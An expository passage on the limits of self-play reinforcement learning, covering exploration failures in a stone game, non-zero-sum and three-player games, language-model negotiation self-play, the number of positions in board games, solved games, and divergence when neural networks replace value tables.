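Even in a game small enough for a full table, self-play can fail to reach optimal play if training stops visiting the one position that would reveal a mistake, if the players have partly shared interests, or if there is a third player.

### A stone game that stays wrong

Suppose a program plays both sides of the stone game and keeps one value for each pile, from the viewpoint of the player to move. When it reaches a pile, it updates the value with the negamax equation and then makes the move that looks best, taking two stones if the moves tie. All values start at 0 except the value for the pile of six, which wrongly starts at +1 even though six is a loss for the player to move.

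| After game | Piles reached | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | +1 | 0 |
| 1 | 7, 5, 3, 1 | +1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | +1 | 0 |
| 2 | 7, 5, 3, 2 | +1 | +1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | +1 | 0 |
| 3 | 7, 5, 3, 1 | +1 | +1 | −1 | 0 | 0 | +1 | 0 |
| 4 | 7, 5, 3, 1 | +1 | +1 | −1 | 0 | +1 | +1 | 0 |
| 5 | 7, 5, 3, 1 | +1 | +1 | −1 | 0 | +1 | +1 | −1 |

In the first four games, taking one stone from seven seems to lose, so the program takes two. In game 4 it correctly learns that a pile of five is a win for the player to move. Both moves from seven now seem to lose, so in game 5 the program records seven as a loss. The tie rule makes it take two again, and every later game goes through the same four piles. The program never reaches a pile of six, so it never learns that taking one stone from seven wins.

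Its results don't reveal the error either. The second player wins every game, just as the table predicts.

The same thing can happen without a deliberate error. If all seven values start at −1, the program rates six as a win in game 2, because taking two from six leaves four, which still has its starting value of −1. By game 5 the program is stuck with the same wrong values for six and seven. If all the values start at 0, the table is correct after seven games. The convergence theorems hold for any starting table, so they require full coverage.

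### Random moves and varied starts

One remedy is to play a random move 10% of the time. The program then takes one stone from seven in 5% of games, so it reaches six after an average of 20 games. Unless another random move interferes, two more games are enough to correct both six and seven.

Positions that need several such moves in a row take much longer to come up. A position ten such moves away from the program's usual play comes up about once in ten trillion games.

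Random moves also change the results. With a correct table and 10% random moves, the first player wins only about 90.5% of games from seven stones. This doesn't affect Q-learning's updates, but a program that learns from the results of finished games would value the pile of seven at 0.81 instead of 1.

Another remedy is to start each game from a randomly chosen pile. One game in seven then starts from six, and neither player has to make a bad move to reach it. Visiting every pile is enough here because the update uses the rules to check both moves. A program with a separate entry for each move would also have to try every move. Varied starts require a way to set up any position and use some of the training on positions that good play never reaches.

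AlphaZero relies mainly on random moves to reach different positions. Trudeau and Bowling (2023) explain in *Targeted Search Control in AlphaZero for Effective Policy Improvement* that it starts every training game from the opening position and draws its moves at random only near the start. After that, it plays the move its search favors, with some noise added to the search. In their Connect Four runs, the random draws ended after ten moves, and AlphaZero visited fewer different positions from that depth on.

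Their alternative, Go-Exploit, keeps an archive of positions. Some games start from the opening and others from a position drawn at random from the archive. One version stores positions from earlier games, while another stores positions that came up only in the look-ahead search. In the stuck stone game, an archive of visited piles would never contain six, but a search from seven would reach it.

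In 9×9 Go, the four versions of Go-Exploit won 75–80% of their games against AlphaZero a third of the way through training and 64–67% at the end. In Connect Four, they won 59–64% at the end. Starting games partway through also makes them shorter, so the same amount of training produced about twice as many finished games to learn from.

Tsai, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Regret-Guided Search Control for Efficient Learning in AlphaZero*, found that this advantage fades. At the end of their training runs, Go-Exploit was 20 Elo points behind AlphaZero in 9×9 Go and 38 behind in Hex, though 20 ahead in Othello. They suggest that late in training, the program can learn little more from most archived positions. Their own method prioritizes positions where the program's estimates differed most from the result of the game. When they used it to train a strong 9×9 Go program further, the program's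 win rate against KataGo, the leading open-source program, rose from 69.3% to 78.2%. The same amount of extra training with AlphaZero or Go-Exploit made no meaningful difference.

In the stuck stone game, the estimates match the results on every pile the program visits, so it has no surprising positions to return to. Tsai and colleagues' method also uses a network to predict which positions in the search tree would be surprising, so it could find six. These methods improve coverage but don't provide the full coverage the theorems assume.

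### When one player's gain is not the other's loss

Even with full coverage, value iteration can fail if the game isn't zero-sum. Zinkevich, Greenwald and Littman give an example with two positions in *Cyclic Equilibria in Markov Games*. We can picture it as two players with one token. Only the player holding the token moves, either keeping it or passing it to the other player. The discount factor is 0.75.

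| Move | Player 1 gets | Player 2 gets |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 keeps | 1 | 0 |
| Player 1 sends | 0 | 3 |
| Player 2 keeps | 3 | 1 |
| Player 2 sends | 0 | 0 |

If Player 2 always keeps the token, Player 1 does better by sending it, which is worth 9 instead of 4. But if Player 1 always sends it, Player 2 does better by sending it back, which is worth 5.14 instead of 4. Player 1 then prefers to keep it, which makes Player 2 prefer to keep it too, and the cycle starts again. No pair of fixed moves is an equilibrium, even though the players take turns and see everything.

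The game has exactly one stationary equilibrium, meaning one in which the move probabilities depend only on the position. In it, Player 1 sends the token two thirds of the time and Player 2 sends it five twelfths of the time. Value iteration doesn't find this equilibrium. Starting from zeros, it falls into a cycle of five sweeps.

At this equilibrium, keeping and sending are both worth 4 to whoever holds the token. In a turn-taking zero-sum game, such a tie would be harmless, because two moves worth the same to one player are also worth the same to the other. In this game, Player 2 gets 6 if Player 1 sends and 4 if Player 1 keeps. Player 2's best policy therefore depends on how often Player 1 sends, which the move values don't show.

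Zinkevich and colleagues prove that for every game of this type, another game has the same equilibrium move values but a different equilibrium. In the token game, we can construct one by adding 0.25 to each of four rewards: what each player gets for sending, and what each gets when the other keeps. Each player now sends half the time, but all eight move values stay the same, so no method that uses only those values can tell the two games apart.

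However, if the players follow the cycle's policies in reverse order, neither can gain by deviating alone. The order is reversed because each sweep adds one move at the start of play. Zinkevich and colleagues call this a cyclic equilibrium and prove that value iteration finds one in every game of this type. In their tests on random turn-taking games, value iteration settled into a cycle of at most 100 policies 99.99% of the time.

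Finding stationary equilibria is also hard for other methods. *The Complexity of Markov Equilibrium in Stochastic Games* (2022) proves that even approximating a stationary equilibrium that holds from every position is *PPAD-hard* in two-player turn-taking games with a discount factor of 1/2. Computer scientists believe PPAD-hard problems have no efficient general solution. The paper's learning algorithm instead finds approximate equilibria in which the policies change over time.

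If a turn-taking game must end, backward induction still finds an equilibrium, but that equilibrium may be poor for both players. In the prisoner's dilemma, a simultaneous game, each player can "give" or "take". A player always earns more by taking, but both earn more if both give than if both take. A self-play method in *Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* converges to both taking.

Self-play can also fail when players share interests. *Guarantees for Self-Play in Multiplayer Games via Polymatrix Decomposability* (MacQueen and Wright, 2023) describes a game in which two players each get 1 if they choose the same letter and 0 otherwise. One program may learn through self-play to choose *a*, and another to choose *b*. Each gets a perfect score with its own copy, but together they get 0. This can't happen with minimax policies in a two-player zero-sum game, because any pair of them is an equilibrium.

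### Language models that negotiate

Liao, Tomlin and Klein (2024), in *Efficacy of Language Model Self-Play in Non-Zero-Sum Games*, tested how much the players' goals matter by changing the scoring of one negotiation game. Two players divide five to seven books, hats and balls, which are worth different amounts to each of them. They exchange messages, then each privately submits a list of the items they want. If the lists don't fit together, both score 0. Otherwise each player's reward is

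own points + λ × the other player's points,

with λ = 1 for cooperation, 0 for mixed motives and −1 for strict competition.

One study trained OpenAI's GPT-3.5 for up to ten rounds. In each round, the model played 500 games against itself and then trained on the conversations that scored above average. The study also collected 1,175 games between models and people.

| Goal | Score with its own copy | Score with people |
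|---|---|---|
| Cooperative | 0.7 → 12.1 | 4.6 → 11.6 |
| Mixed | 0.4 → 5.8 | 0.8 → 4.9 |

The highest possible self-play averages were 15 for the cooperative game and 7.5 for the mixed one. Self-play therefore helped a lot in the two versions without a minimax guarantee, and the improvement carried over to games with people.

Most of the improvement came from completing more deals, not from bargaining better. In the mixed game, the share of self-play games that ended in agreement rose from 6.8% to 96.4%. When games with people ended in agreement, scores hardly changed with more training.

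The competitive version had the worst results. Its average self-play score is always 0, so Liao and colleagues tested the model against GPT-4 instead and found no significant improvement. About 95% of its preliminary games with people ended without agreement. The model had learned to list the items the other player should get instead of the items it should get itself. When two copies both do this, their lists are still compatible, but deals with anyone else usually fail.

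This doesn't contradict the theorems. Training on a few rounds of above-average conversations has no convergence proof, and very few of the early games gave the model anything useful to learn from. Perfect play in this version would also be a poor model for negotiators. A player who always claims every item either fails to agree and scores 0, or gets everything. Both players can guarantee at least 0 this way, so the minimax value is 0 and never compromising is already minimax play.

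*SPIRAL* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) had more success with zero-sum games. It trained models by self-play on tic-tac-toe, Kuhn poker (a simple form of poker) and a trading game, with the aim of improving their general reasoning. Every game ended in a win, a loss or a draw, so even the trading game was zero-sum. Self-play on all three games raised Qwen3-4B-Base's average score on eight reasoning benchmarks from 34.0% to 44.5%. Training the same model to imitate 25,000 expert games raised it only to 39.7%. Some other models improved much less from self-play. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, for example, gained 2 percentage points.

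A model's reasoning seems to improve more when its opponent improves along with it. When the model trained against a fixed opponent, Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, its win rate rose from 0% to 62.5%, but its reasoning scores improved less than with self-play. Throughout self-play, it won about half its games against a slightly older copy of itself.

SPIRAL also corrects for unequal roles. The player who moves first in tic-tac-toe has an advantage, so the method compares each result with the average for that role in that game. Without this correction, the model soon stopped writing out its reasoning, and its benchmark scores fell.

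The minimax theorems do not show whether skill at these games carries over to mathematics. The model trained on all three games had a 54.3% win rate in tic-tac-toe against Gemini 2.0 Flash, but win rates against particular opponents do not show how close the models came to minimax play.

### Why a third player removes the guarantee

In a two-player zero-sum game, an opponent's mistake can never leave a minimax player with less than the guaranteed result, but when there are three players, one opponent's change of policy can hurt you and benefit the other opponent.

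*Securing Equal Share* (Ge, Wang and colleagues, 2024) shows this with a voting game. Three players each choose 0 or 1. If all three agree, nobody gains or loses. Otherwise, the two in the majority get 0.5 each and the third player loses 1. The payoffs always sum to zero.

"Everyone chooses 0" and "everyone chooses 1" are both equilibria, because anyone who switches alone loses 1. Self-play can settle on either, since all three players are copies of the same program. Suppose it settles on 0, and the program then plays against two opponents who have learned to choose 1. Each player's policy belongs to an equilibrium, but the program loses 1 every round.

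Choosing at random doesn't solve the problem. A player who chooses 0 half the time loses an average of 0.5 per round against two opponents who always choose 1. Any other fixed probability can do worse, because both opponents might choose the side the player picks less often. The player can therefore guarantee an average of only −0.5 per round, although every player gets 0 at the equilibria above. To do better, the player has to find out what the others are doing.

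Ge and colleagues tested this with two fixed opponents who each chose 1 in 51% of rounds. The best reply is always to choose 1, which earns about 0.01 per round. Of 100 self-play runs from scratch, 52 settled on always choosing 0, which loses about 0.01 per round. A method that learned directly from the opponents' play chose 1 in every run. In a second game, with 30 players, all the self-play methods settled on an equilibrium policy that lost 12.67 per round against the chosen opponents, while the direct method gained 1.

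The opponents can harm a player without losing anything themselves. In a game from MacQueen and Wright, Players 1 and 2 attack each other, and Player 0 relaxes instead of defending. This is an equilibrium in which everyone gets 0. If only one attacker turns on Player 0, that attacker gains 1 from Player 0 but loses 1 to the other attacker, and so still gets 0. If both turn on Player 0, each gains 1 and Player 0 loses 2.

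Making a game zero-sum therefore isn't enough. *Successful Nash Equilibrium Agent for a 3-Player Imperfect-Information Game* (2018) points out that any two-player game becomes a three-player zero-sum game if we add a dummy player who makes no choices and receives minus the sum of the other two payoffs. Adding a dummy to the token game makes it zero-sum, but value iteration still goes around the same cycle.

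Self-play can still work well with more players. Programs based on it have beaten professionals at multiplayer poker, and MacQueen and Wright offer a possible explanation. They prove that a self-play policy's losses against new opponents are limited if the game is close to a set of separate two-player constant-sum games, and if equilibrium play in the whole game is close to equilibrium in each of them. Their experiments on Leduc poker, a simplified version, suggest that self-play ends up among policies for which these conditions approximately hold.

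## Why large games do not fit in a table

The theorems assume that a program can store an entry for every position in its game and keep returning to each one. That's easy for a game with seven stones. Whether it's possible for a larger game depends on the number of positions, which researchers have counted exactly for some games and estimated for others.

### Counting the positions

In noughts and crosses, each of the nine squares is empty or holds one of two marks, so there are 3⁹ = 19,683 arrangements. Only 5,478 of them can occur in play, because players alternate and stop when somebody wins. In Connect Four, players drop discs into seven columns of six cells and try to line up four. *Strongly Solving 7 × 6 ConnectFour on Consumer Grade Hardware* (Böck, 2025) confirms that the game has exactly 4,531,985,219,092 positions. For checkers, Jonathan Schaeffer's team at the University of Alberta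 counted about 5 × 10²⁰ arrangements of the pieces, including some that can't be reached in play.

A Go position is legal if every connected group of stones touches at least one empty point. A 2×2 board has 81 possible arrangements. Sixteen are illegal because they leave no empty point, and eight more because two opposing stones cut a stone off from the only empty point, so 57 are legal. *Combinatorics of Go* (Tromp and Farnebäck, 2016) gives the exact number of legal positions on the full 19×19 board, which is about 2.08 × 10¹⁷⁰.

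Nobody could list that many positions, so their program counts them by filling the board one point at a time and storing only the border between the filled and unfilled parts: the colors there, which stones still need an empty neighbor, and which of those are connected. Two half-filled boards with the same border can be completed in the same ways, so the program counts them together. There are at most about 363 billion kinds of border, and the calculation took over 250,000 processor-hours.

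The number of legal chess positions has only been estimated. In *The number of legal chess positions is ~ 4.8 * 10^44*, Tromp (2025) constructed a numbered set of 8.7 × 10⁴⁵ arrangements that includes every legal position, drew two million at random, and worked with other programmers to determine which could occur in a real game. About 5.5% were legal, which gives an estimate of 4.82 × 10⁴⁴ legal positions, with a 95% margin of error of 0.03 × 10⁴⁴.

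The figures for the other two games are rougher. Boige and colleagues estimate that 7×7 Hex, in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of the board, has about 10²² positions. *Othello is Solved* (2023) cites an estimate of about 10²⁸ for Othello.

| Game | Positions | Kind of figure | Table at one byte each | One visit to each, at a billion per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noughts and crosses | 5,478 | exact | 5.5 kilobytes | 5 microseconds |
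| Connect Four | 4.5 × 10¹² | exact | 4.5 terabytes | 76 minutes |
| Checkers | 5.0 × 10²⁰ | exact | 0.5 zettabytes | 16,000 years |
| 7×7 Hex | 10²² | estimate | 10 zettabytes | 320,000 years |
| Othello | 10²⁸ | estimate | 10 million zettabytes | 320 billion years |
| Chess | 4.8 × 10⁴⁴ | estimate | 4.8 × 10²³ zettabytes | 1.5 × 10²⁸ years |
| 19×19 Go | 2.1 × 10¹⁷⁰ | exact | 2.1 × 10¹⁴⁹ zettabytes | 6.6 × 10¹⁵³ years |

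A zettabyte is 10²¹ bytes. A table with a separate entry for each move would be larger still, up to seven times larger in Connect Four.

For Go, the number of board arrangements understates the size of the table. Many rule sets include superko, which forbids recreating an earlier arrangement of the whole board. The legal moves then depend on earlier boards, so a position, in the sense the theorems need, has to include those boards too. *Solving Go under Positional Superko* (Kharma and Schintke, 2026) reports that an older solver took 3.3 seconds to solve 4×4 Go under a simpler repetition rule and 1.1 hours under a form of superko.

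### What storage allows

A table for Connect Four fits on one hard drive. One for checkers would need about 17 million drives of 30 terabytes each, which is conceivable but extremely expensive. The research firm IDC put all the storage installed worldwide at about 6.7 zettabytes in 2020 and expected it to grow by about 19% a year. At that rate it would reach about 19 zettabytes in 2026. A table for 7×7 Hex would take up roughly half of that, and one for Othello would need about 500,000 times the 2026 total.

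A table for chess would weigh about 2.2 × 10¹⁹ kilograms, or 1/3,300 of the Moon's mass, even if each entry took only one silicon atom. No law of physics rules this out, but nobody knows how to build such a memory, let alone fill it.

A table of every Go position would not fit in the observable universe. In *Computational capacity of the universe* (2002), the physicist Seth Lloyd calculated that all the matter and radiation in the observable universe can hold about 10⁹⁰ bits, so each bit would have to cover 2 × 10⁸⁰ positions. His larger estimate of 10¹²⁰ bits, which also counts information in the gravitational field, is still far too small.

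Compression helps, but not nearly enough for the largest games. Böck compressed the complete Connect Four table, with a win, draw or loss for every position, into 89.6 gigabytes, about a fiftieth of the size in the table above. The computation took 47 hours on one processor core. His method represents sets of positions as a diagram of yes-or-no questions about the cells and merges branches that lead to the same answers. In Go, the full count includes rotated, mirrored and color-reversed versions of the same board, as *Number of Go positions computed at last* (Tromp, 2016) confirms. Counting each group of equivalent boards once divides the total by about 16, which still leaves 1.3 × 10¹⁶⁹ positions.

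### What time allows

A table is useless until a program has filled it in, which means visiting every entry at least once. Plaat calculates that visiting 10⁴⁷ chess positions at one nanosecond each would take 3 × 10³⁰ years. With Tromp's smaller count of positions, it would take 1.5 × 10²⁸ years, about a billion billion times the age of the universe. A million processors working in parallel could visit every checkers position in six days, but chess would still take 10²² years.

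Each position must be visited at least once. A program that works backwards from finished games can finish with little more than one visit per position, but value iteration may need as many sweeps through all the positions as the longest game has moves. Learning from play takes even longer, because in the hardest cases the number of games required grows at least in proportion to the number of positions.

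### Three meanings of "solved"

*The fundamental theorem of finite games* (Hamkins, 2025) states that in every finite two-player game without chance or hidden information, either one player can force a win or both can force a draw. The theorem doesn't establish which, and nobody knows which is true of chess.

Researchers call a game ultra-weakly solved when they know the result of perfect play from the starting position. It is weakly solved when they also have a strategy that secures that result, and strongly solved when they can find the right move in every position, including positions that arise only after mistakes.

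In Hex, we can prove that the first player has a winning strategy on every board, but the proof doesn't tell us how to play it. A game of Hex can't end in a draw, and an extra stone never hurts its owner. Suppose the second player had a winning strategy. The first player could then place a stone anywhere and follow that strategy as if playing second, placing a stone at random whenever the strategy calls for a point already taken. Both players would then win, which is impossible, so the first player must have the winning strategy.

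The self-play theorems guarantee correct values in every position, so a program that met their conditions would strongly solve its game, which is a much stronger result than perfect play from the starting position.

### Proving a result without visiting everything

The stone game can be played from seven stones to the end in 21 ways, but a proof that the first player wins needs only four of them. The proof has to cover every move the opponent could make, but only one good move at each of the first player's turns. The first player starts by taking one stone, and the opponent has two possible replies. The first player answers each by leaving three stones, and the opponent again has two replies, which makes four lines of play.

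Alpha-beta search applies the same idea when results can be better or worse by degrees. Suppose the search has found that move A secures at least a draw. It then looks at move B and finds a reply that beats it. B is worse than A whatever the other replies would have led to, so the search skips them. If every position has w moves and the game lasts d moves, there are wᵈ lines of play, and Plaat gives the smallest number that proves the result as

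w^(d/2, rounded up) + w^(d/2, rounded down) − 1.

With ten moves per position and a depth of six, alpha-beta search can examine as few as 1,999 lines instead of a million. It reaches this minimum only if it tries the best move first in every position. If it tries moves in the worst order, it saves nothing, though Plaat reports that strong programs try the best move first in more than 90% of positions.

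The formula counts lines of play, but many lines pass through the same positions. Solvers therefore store the positions they have already searched in a transposition table, and the saving in positions is smaller than the saving in lines. *Semi-Strongly solved* (2024) gives figures for Othello on a 6×6 board. A partial count of the positions that play can reach already gives 4.47 trillion, and the square root of that is 2.1 million. The weak solution required searching 1.34 billion positions. An intermediate kind of solution, which covers every position that can arise as long as one player makes no mistakes, required searching 43 billion.

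Superko, which forbids recreating an earlier board, makes a transposition table unreliable because a proof found after one history may use a move that another history forbids. Kharma and Schintke prove that a stored win remains valid after a different history if three conditions hold. The main condition is that the winner's moves in the proof never recreate a board from that history. The loser's moves may do so, because forbidding them only reduces the loser's options. Reusing proofs in this way cut the search by a factor of about 6,000 compared with reusing them only after an identical history.

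### Endgame tables and the record so far

A table can also cover just the end of a game. For chess, a program works backwards from every checkmate, as in the stone game, and the positions it can't mark as won or lost are draws. *Truth From Zero?* (2017), a blog post comparing AlphaZero with perfect play, describes such tables for all endings with up to seven pieces, which Victor Zakharov and Vladimir Makhnichev calculated on a Moscow supercomputer. Some of the wins take more than 500 moves.

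Schaeffer's team solved checkers in 2007 by searching forward from the starting position until they reached positions in a table of all those with ten or fewer pieces. The table covers 39 trillion positions in 237 gigabytes. The proof took about 10¹⁴ calculations, one for every five million positions in the game, and showed that perfect play ends in a draw. At the same ratio of calculations to positions, a proof for chess would take about 10³⁸ calculations, or 3 × 10²¹ years at a billion per second. There is no particular reason to expect the same ratio, but it would have to be vastly smaller for a chess proof to be feasible.

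*Othello is Solved* reported a weak solution of the full 8×8 game, which is also a draw. Its search used an improved version of existing Othello software and explored far fewer positions than earlier research had predicted.

Go has still been solved only on tiny boards. Kharma and Schintke's solver proves the result of 5×5 Go in 16 minutes on six processor threads, while the previous best program needed 5.25 hours with six processes. To show that Black wins by v points, the solver proves that Black still wins after giving White v − ½ extra points but loses after giving v + ½. It has found the first known values under superko for 23 boards, none with more than 30 intersections, compared with 361 on a full board.

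| Game | What is known in late 2026 | Result of perfect play |
|---|---|---|
| Noughts and crosses | right move everywhere | draw |
| Connect Four | right move everywhere | first player wins |
| 7×7 Hex | right move everywhere | first player wins |
| Checkers | strategy from the start | draw |
| Othello | strategy from the start | draw |
| Go, many boards up to 30 points | result and strategy from the start | depends on the board and rules |
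| Chess | right move with up to seven pieces | unknown |
| 19×19 Go | no solution | unknown |

Chess was still unsolved in September 2026, when Musk said that it would be entirely solved, as Dornbusch (2026) reports in *Elon Musk affirme que les échecs seront « entièrement résolus »*. *Strongly Solving 2048 4x3* (2025) gives the solution, on a reduced board, to 2048, a one-player sliding-tile game with random new tiles.

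Strong solutions don't always need a stored table. James Allen and Victor Allis independently solved Connect Four in 1988, decades before Böck's complete table. The search program that Boige and colleagues use evaluates any Connect Four position in under a second. *Collapsi is strongly solved* (2025) describes a search that finds the best move in a small two-player card game in about 0.4 milliseconds, so storing the answers would have little value. Searching on demand works because these games are small enough, or have enough exploitable structure, for a program to reach the end of the game from any position.

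### Could a small rule replace the table?

A game can have a huge number of positions and still be simple to play perfectly. The rule "leave a multiple of three" works for a pile of any size. No computer could hold the table for a pile of 10¹⁷⁰ stones, but anyone can work out the right move. Dividing 10¹⁷⁰ by three leaves a remainder of 1, so the player takes one stone.

Nim is a better comparison with Go because its games can be short. Players take turns removing any number of stones from one of several heaps, and whoever takes the last stone wins. With 57 heaps of up to 1,000 stones each, Nim has about 10¹⁷¹ positions, more than Go. Charles Bouton published a rule for perfect play in 1901. The player writes the heap sizes in binary, one under another, and makes a move that leaves an even number of 1s in every column. For example, heaps of 1, 4 and 6 are 001, 100 and 110, which have an odd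 number of 1s in the last two columns. Taking one stone from the heap of 6 changes 110 to 101 and makes every column even.

The rule works because any move changes exactly one row, so if all the columns were even, the move makes at least one column odd. If some column is odd, the player can pick a heap with a 1 in the leftmost odd column and reduce it to make all the columns even again. The player who follows the rule therefore always has a reply and eventually takes the last stone.

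The storage limit rules out a full table for Go, but not perfect play. A short program that searches every line of play to the end would play perfectly, given enough time. A useful rule would have to be both short and fast, and the storage limit doesn't settle whether one exists.

Tromp and Farnebäck cite a 1983 proof by J. M. Robson that Go with the basic repetition rule is *EXPTIME-complete*. This means that no method can judge every position correctly on every size of board while keeping its running time below a fixed power of the board's size. The proof does not apply to the 19×19 board alone, so a fast perfect rule might still exist for that board.

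Small cases make a compact rule look hard to find, though, because it would have to handle exceptions and differences between rule sets. Go players learn never to fill their own eyes, the enclosed empty points that keep a group alive. Kharma and Schintke found an exception on a 1×12 board. With White given 1.5 extra points, their solver could prove Black's win only when they let it consider such moves. In one proof, Black fills an eye on move 31 and White immediately captures three stones, but the sacrifice changes which boards can recur later, and Black needs that change to win. The result can also depend on the repetition rule. On a 4×7 board, Black wins by 28 points under the simpler rule but by only 12 under superko.

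Self-play with a table won't find a compact rule even where one exists. Each entry is independent, so learning that piles of three and six stones are losses doesn't change the entry for nine. A person can guess the pattern from the finished table for small piles and prove it, but the convergence theorems contain no such step.

A formula that uses the same numbers for every position, such as a neural network, can apply what it learns from one position to others. Whether that helps depends on which positions it treats as similar. In Nim, heaps of 1, 4 and 5 are a loss for the player to move, while heaps of 1, 4 and 6 are a win, though they differ by only one stone. A formula that gives similar heaps similar values would get one of them wrong, however many games it was trained on. The compact rule for Nim depends on whether the number of 1s in each binary place of the heap sizes is odd or even,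 and nothing in the rules of self-play directs the program to look for that pattern.

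## What happens to the proofs when a neural network replaces the table

A neural network uses the same weights for every position, so correcting one estimate changes others, including estimates for positions that training never visited. This breaks a step in each of the tabular proofs. The same failures occur with formulas that have only one or two adjustable numbers, so they don't depend on anything peculiar to neural networks.

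### The stone game on a straight line

The proof for games that must end requires that once a sweep has computed a position's value from correct entries, later sweeps do not change it. Suppose a program replaces the seven entries of the stone game with the straight line a + b·n from the first section. In each round it sweeps all seven piles as before, then chooses the a and b that minimize the squared error over the seven results.

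| Stones left | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True value | +1 | +1 | −1 | +1 | +1 | −1 | +1 |
| First sweep | +1 | +1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Line fitted to it | 0.82 | 0.64 | 0.46 | 0.29 | 0.11 | −0.07 | −0.25 |
| Line after many rounds | 0.63 | 0.47 | 0.32 | 0.17 | 0.01 | −0.14 | −0.29 |

The first sweep computes the correct values for piles of one and two, but fitting the line makes both wrong because the line also has to pass near five zeros. The next sweep uses these wrong values to compute the value of three stones and gets −0.64 instead of −1.

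The rounds converge to the last row of the table. Because the line gives larger piles worse values for the opponent, the program takes one stone whenever it can't win immediately. Starting from seven, it loses to the same replies that beat "always take one". Its exploitability is 2, the maximum, even though every sweep was exact and covered every pile.

No straight line comes close to the true values of this game. The formula with one number for each remainder on division by three can represent them, and with it the same procedure approaches them. But the procedure no longer reaches them in a fixed number of rounds, because each fit still mixes settled piles with unsettled ones.

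### Two positions that diverge

A program may never find the true values, even if its formula can represent them exactly. The standard example comes from work by John Tsitsiklis and Benjamin Van Roy in the 1990s, and Bertsekas (2019) presents it in a lecture in *Reinforcement Learning and Optimal Control*. There are two positions. The first leads to the second, the second leads back to itself, and every reward is zero, so both true values are zero. The program estimates the two values as w and 2w, so w = 0 would be exactly right.

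Each position is followed by the second one, whose estimate is 2w, so a sweep gives both positions the target 2γw. The program then picks the new number w′ that minimizes

(w′ − 2γw)² + (2w′ − 2γw)².

Setting the derivative to zero gives 5w′ = 6γw, so

w′ = (6γ/5) w.

If γ is above 5/6, every round moves the estimates further from zero. At γ = 0.9, w grows by 8% per round, so it goes from 1 to about 2,200 in 100 rounds. With a table, 100 rounds would shrink the error to less than a ten-thousandth of its starting size. If two players take turns in this game, the targets become −2γw. The estimates then change sign every round, but their size grows just as fast.

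The contraction proof fails here because a sweep shrinks the largest error over all positions, while a least-squares fit limits the sum of the squared errors.

| Stage of one round | Largest error | Square root of summed squares |
|---|---|---|
| Before the sweep | 2w | 2.24w |
| After the sweep | 2γw | 2.83γw |
| After the fit | 2.4γw | 2.68γw |

The sweep reduces the largest error to γ times its previous size, but the fit then increases it by a fifth. The sweep also increases the square root of the summed squared errors by a factor of 1.26γ before the fit reduces it. A table avoids this problem because it stores the targets exactly and needs no fit.

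### The deadly triad

Whether w diverges also depends on how often each position appears in the training data. If the first position makes up a share p of the data, the fit multiplies w by 2γ(2 − p)/(4 − 3p).

| Share of data from the first position | Factor per round | Diverges when γ is above |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | γ | never |
| 10% | 1.03γ | 0.974 |
| 50% | 1.20γ | 0.833 |
| 99% | 1.96γ | 0.510 |

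A program that simply plays this game leaves the first position after one move and never returns, so almost all its data come from the second position, and w shrinks. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (Kang, 2026) proves a general version of this for a program that evaluates one fixed policy with a linear formula (a weighted sum of fixed features) and samples each position as often as the policy visits it in the long run. The proof tracks the difference between any two sets of estimates.

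1. After a sweep, the difference at each position is γ times the average difference at the positions that can follow it.
2. The square of an average is never more than the average of the squares.
3. In the long run, the policy enters each position as often as it leaves it. Averaging over next positions therefore gives every position the same weight it had before, and the sweep multiplies the root-mean-square difference by at most γ.
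4. A least-squares fit with the same weights can't increase that difference.

The sweep and the fit now shrink the same quantity, so together they form a contraction. The estimates therefore converge, but they reach the policy's true values only if the formula can represent those values. Step 3 fails if the data are off-policy, meaning that they come from a different policy or from the same policy with extra visits to some positions.

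Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto use the name *deadly triad* for the combination of function approximation, bootstrapping (computing targets from the program's own estimates) and off-policy data. Removing any one of the three stops the divergence in the two-position example. If each position has its own table entry, both errors shrink by the factor γ. If the program adds up the rewards it actually receives instead of bootstrapping, every target is zero and the first fit gives w = 0. If the data is on-policy, w shrinks as in the proof.

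This conflicts with full coverage, because starting games from varied positions makes the data off-policy. In the two-position example at γ = 0.99, w diverges once the first position supplies more than 3.9% of the data. Restarting from that position every 25 moves brings its share to 4%, which is enough to make w diverge.

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes a larger example that Leemon Baird published in 1995. Five outer positions all lead to a sixth, and the program samples all six equally often. When Q-learning uses a linear formula in this example, the weights grow without limit. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that deep Q-learning, which trains a neural network on stored experience, has all three elements of the triad.

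A common safeguard is a target network, a frozen copy of the network that supplies the targets while the program trains the working copy. Kang shows that if the program finishes each fit before it refreshes the frozen copy, the method is the repeated sweep and fit described above. It can therefore diverge in the same way. In the two-position example, w grows even though the targets stay frozen during each fit.

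According to the economics survey, any two of the three ingredients are safe together, which would explain why Gerald Tesauro's backgammon program TD-Gammon succeeded in the early 1990s. It bootstrapped and used a network, but it learned from its own current play. However, the proof doesn't cover TD-Gammon, because its network was not a linear formula and its policy kept changing. Plaat also mentions an example of on-policy training that diverges. Training can still be stable without a guarantee, as it was in the self-play runs of Boige and colleagues.

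### Policies that never settle

AlphaZero learns its value estimates from the results of finished games instead of by bootstrapping, which removes one ingredient of the triad. Policy iteration can still go wrong with function approximation alone. The policy improvement theorem requires the new move to be at least as good as the old one in every position. A program that trains on its own games fits its network to the positions it visits, but it chooses moves by comparing them with moves that lead to positions it doesn't visit.

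*Understanding the Pathologies of Approximate Policy Evaluation when Combined with Greedification* (Young and Sutton, 2020) isolates this problem with three tiny one-player games. From the start, going left leads through positions B and D to the end, and going right leads through C and E. Going right is always worth 2 and going left 0. The formula uses one number for both B and E, and another for both C and D. In each round, the program fits the two numbers exactly to the true values of the positions on its current path, then picks whichever first move looks better.

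| Game | True values of B, D | True values of C, E | On the left path, C seems worth | On the right path, B seems worth | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0, 1 | 2, 3 | 1 | 3 | switches forever |
| 2 | 0, −1 | 2, −1 | −1 | −1 | keeps its first path |
| 3 | 0, −1 | 2, 3 | −1 | 3 | always ends up going left |

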